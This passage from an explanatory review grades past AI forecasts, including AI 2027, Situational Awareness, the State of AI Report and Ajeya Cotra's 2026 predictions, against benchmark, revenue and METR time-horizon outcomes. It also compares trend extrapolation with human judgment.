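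The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official rating of the danger its models posed in each of four areas. OpenAI dropped one area, persuasion, and raised its ratings in the other three. The median forecasts gave a 60% chance of an increase for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Respondents had doubted that models would soon give much help to non-experts trying to make such weapons. The three forecasts have a combined Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time.

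Some well-known forecasters did well, including Ajeya Cotra, who came third. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, among the project's staff who agreed to be named, Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. Kokotajlo's and Larsen's scores suffered most on RE-Bench, where they predicted more progress than there was.

### Grading AI 2027

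*AI 2027* describes a scenario that its authors have since graded twice. In early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

Progress relative to the scenario varied widely across measures. The scenario predicted that SWE-bench scores would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, while the scenario's leading company reached that value in June. The time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central run of the team's April 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace shown in the team's published graph, which contained an error.

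The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Seven of the fifteen predictions were about compute, where progress was mostly on schedule. Averaging within each category first gives 58–66%, while the individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the category method because their main uncertainty is how capable a given amount of compute will make a model. Their reason is sensible, but the choice has a large effect. The scenario allowed 23 months from its publication to the arrival of a superhuman coder. At 84% of the scenario's pace, the coder would arrive around July 2027, and at 58% around August 2028.

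When the team regraded the scenario in August 2026, it estimated a pace of 70–90%. This doesn't necessarily mean that progress sped up, because the team had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the badly missed SWE-bench one, and the compute predictions for late 2025. The biggest error it found in August was in how much the public would worry about AI. The scenario had also described China merging its AI companies' efforts into a national project in mid-2026, which the team conceded had not happened.

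AI 2027's authors judged most of its descriptive predictions to be on pace, but these are easier to grade generously than numerical ones. The scenario put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, and its authors now think the lead is two months at most. FutureSearch, an outside forecasting company, thinks Claude Mythos bears out the prediction that AI would become good at hacking. Mythos found and exploited a bug that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

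### Other graded predictions

Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* extrapolated effective compute and argued that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. Two years later, an EA Forum user graded eight of its main predictions. Three were on track: effective compute was growing about tenfold a year, investment had risen hugely, and models outperformed college graduates at many kinds of office work. One, that open-source models would fade, was wrong, since they were only three to six months behind the best closed models. Two were still open, including AGI by 2027, and two were too early to grade.

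The predictions that have come true are mostly about inputs and near-term abilities, so they support the essay's trends more than its conclusion. Assessments of these predictions also go out of date quickly. One assessment put AI revenue well behind the essay's figure of about $100 billion a year, but by August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached that rate. Whether the prediction was correct still depends on whether their revenue should be combined.

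The State of AI Report (2026), an annual industry review that ends with predictions for the next 12 months, has the longest public record of forecasts. The report grades its own predictions since 2018 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its predictions about companies and research were right more often than those about investment and geopolitics. Many of the misses came true later than predicted. In 2018 the report predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become an open part of the US–China trade dispute within a year, but this didn't happen until about 2022.

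A hit rate of 48% is hard to interpret because the predictions don't include probabilities. It would be excellent for long shots and poor for near-certainties.

### Forecasts for 2026

In a January 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reviewed her 2025 forecasts. She had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and far too pessimistic about revenue, which she had expected to reach $17 billion. She then forecast that the longest 50% time horizon METR reported by the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance of it exceeding 15 hours and a 20% chance of it exceeding 40.

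When Cotra made her forecast, the longest time horizon on record was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Extending the trend since 2019 gave slightly under 20 hours, and she added a few more because growth seemed to have sped up. METR then estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Within weeks of making the forecast, Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence (2026) that it was much too low and that she now expected more than 100 hours.

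Cotra is probably right, but her forecast hasn't resolved yet. METR's time horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a lower bound barely above the old record, and METR's current tasks can't reliably measure horizons near 100 hours. She also relied on other evidence. Of the 19 tasks in METR's set that would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once, and AI agents had written working web browsers and compilers.

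Her ten forecasts of particular tasks are easier to check. She gave five of them about an 80% chance and five harder ones about 20%. By mid-August, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) counted a Pokémon game and the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad as done, and a simple story-based computer game as probably done. Of the harder five, AI had arguably managed one, a publishable mathematics paper, but it was nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests.

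Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. The number of milestones reached is also consistent with her forecasts being well calibrated, since she had expected AI to complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December. Two AI models did much of the grading. Their grades differed on whether AI could organise a child's birthday party, and Cotra left that task marked as unclear.

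The LEAP panel's forecasts looked too low even sooner. Its experts expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on May 8, before the survey closed.

### Trend extrapolation and human judgment

Of these exercises, only the XPT formally scored people against simple rules on the same questions. One rule assumed that nothing would change, and the other extended the current trend. Individual participants, including superforecasters, did not beat either rule. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

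That result covers all 38 questions, on subjects from bioweapons to renewable energy. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A no-change rule would have failed badly on MATH. The XPT therefore supports starting from a trend, but it doesn't show that extrapolation beats judgment on AI questions.

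The other evidence comes from single cases, which point in different directions. Respondents who ignored the trend on Cybench made forecasts that were too low. In Biological Anchors, Cotra assumed slower algorithmic progress than had been measured, which also made her forecast worse. But when she raised her time-horizon forecast to 24 hours from the trend's figure of just under 20, she probably moved it in the right direction. Respondents who extrapolated revenue growth of two to three times a year made forecasts that were much too low. Some respondents argued that SWE-bench scores would rise quickly because scores usually do once they reach the middle of the range, and their forecasts were too high.

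Extrapolation works poorly when there is little history to extend or when a single model causes a jump. *MATH* had barely any history in 2021, and its record score rose by 43 points in a day. One LessWrong user suggested looking at how scores on other new benchmarks had changed after their release. On an older language test, the best score had gone from 7% to 49% within a year, which would at least have justified a wider forecast range. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that extrapolation assumes continuity and cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus.

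Which trend forecasters extrapolate can matter more than whether they rely on a trend or on judgment. LEAP's experts may have extrapolated well, since their forecast of 3.4 hours fits METR's original seven-month doubling time. A doubling time of four months, closer to the recent pace, would have given 6.4 hours.

### From one-year results to ten-year forecasts

One year of data can't distinguish well between growth rates that imply very different arrival dates. Suppose one forecaster thinks effective compute grows 3× a year and another thinks it grows 10×. If the target is twelve orders of magnitude away, their predicted arrival dates are 13 years apart. But after one year, their compute forecasts differ by only about half an order of magnitude. An audit of *Situational Awareness* found that individual models were scattered around the trend by about that much in either direction, so a single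 new model could seem to support either forecaster. After four years, the forecasts differ by about two orders of magnitude, and the data should clearly favour one of them.

Accuracy on short-range questions has also been a poor guide to whose long-range views to trust. In the XPT, participants' short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risks facing humanity by 2100. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast benchmark results about as accurately as people who expected it later. Two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about when AGI will arrive if one of them thinks benchmarks leave out most of what makes a worker useful.

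Prieto found that Metaculus forecasts looking about two years ahead were no less accurate than those looking less than one year ahead. This is mildly encouraging, but most AGI forecasts look much further ahead than two years. Evidence from longer periods is scarce and discouraging. Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* places the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973, and finds that few experts after that treated human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because the earlier optimism had failed.

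In the 2016 survey, the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of proving and generating top-level mathematical theorems within ten years, and a 50% chance within fifty. In 2023 this forecast counted in the experts' favour, because AI still couldn't do this. By August 2026, AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions. The milestone also requires AI to come up with the theorems, so it may not have been met yet, but a median date of 2066 now looks decades too late.

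Short-range results are most useful when the errors are consistently in the same direction. Forecasters underestimated language models' benchmark scores on Hypermind in 2022, again in 2023, and in both the XPT and the Metaculus tournament. Someone relying on those forecasts had good reason to expect faster progress than they predicted. By 2025, the AI Digest medians were too high on one benchmark, clearly too low on two and nearly exact on the other two, so adjusting forecasts upward might no longer help.

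The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he hasn't, their Brier scores on that question will differ by less than 0.01. If he has, they will differ by about 0.15.
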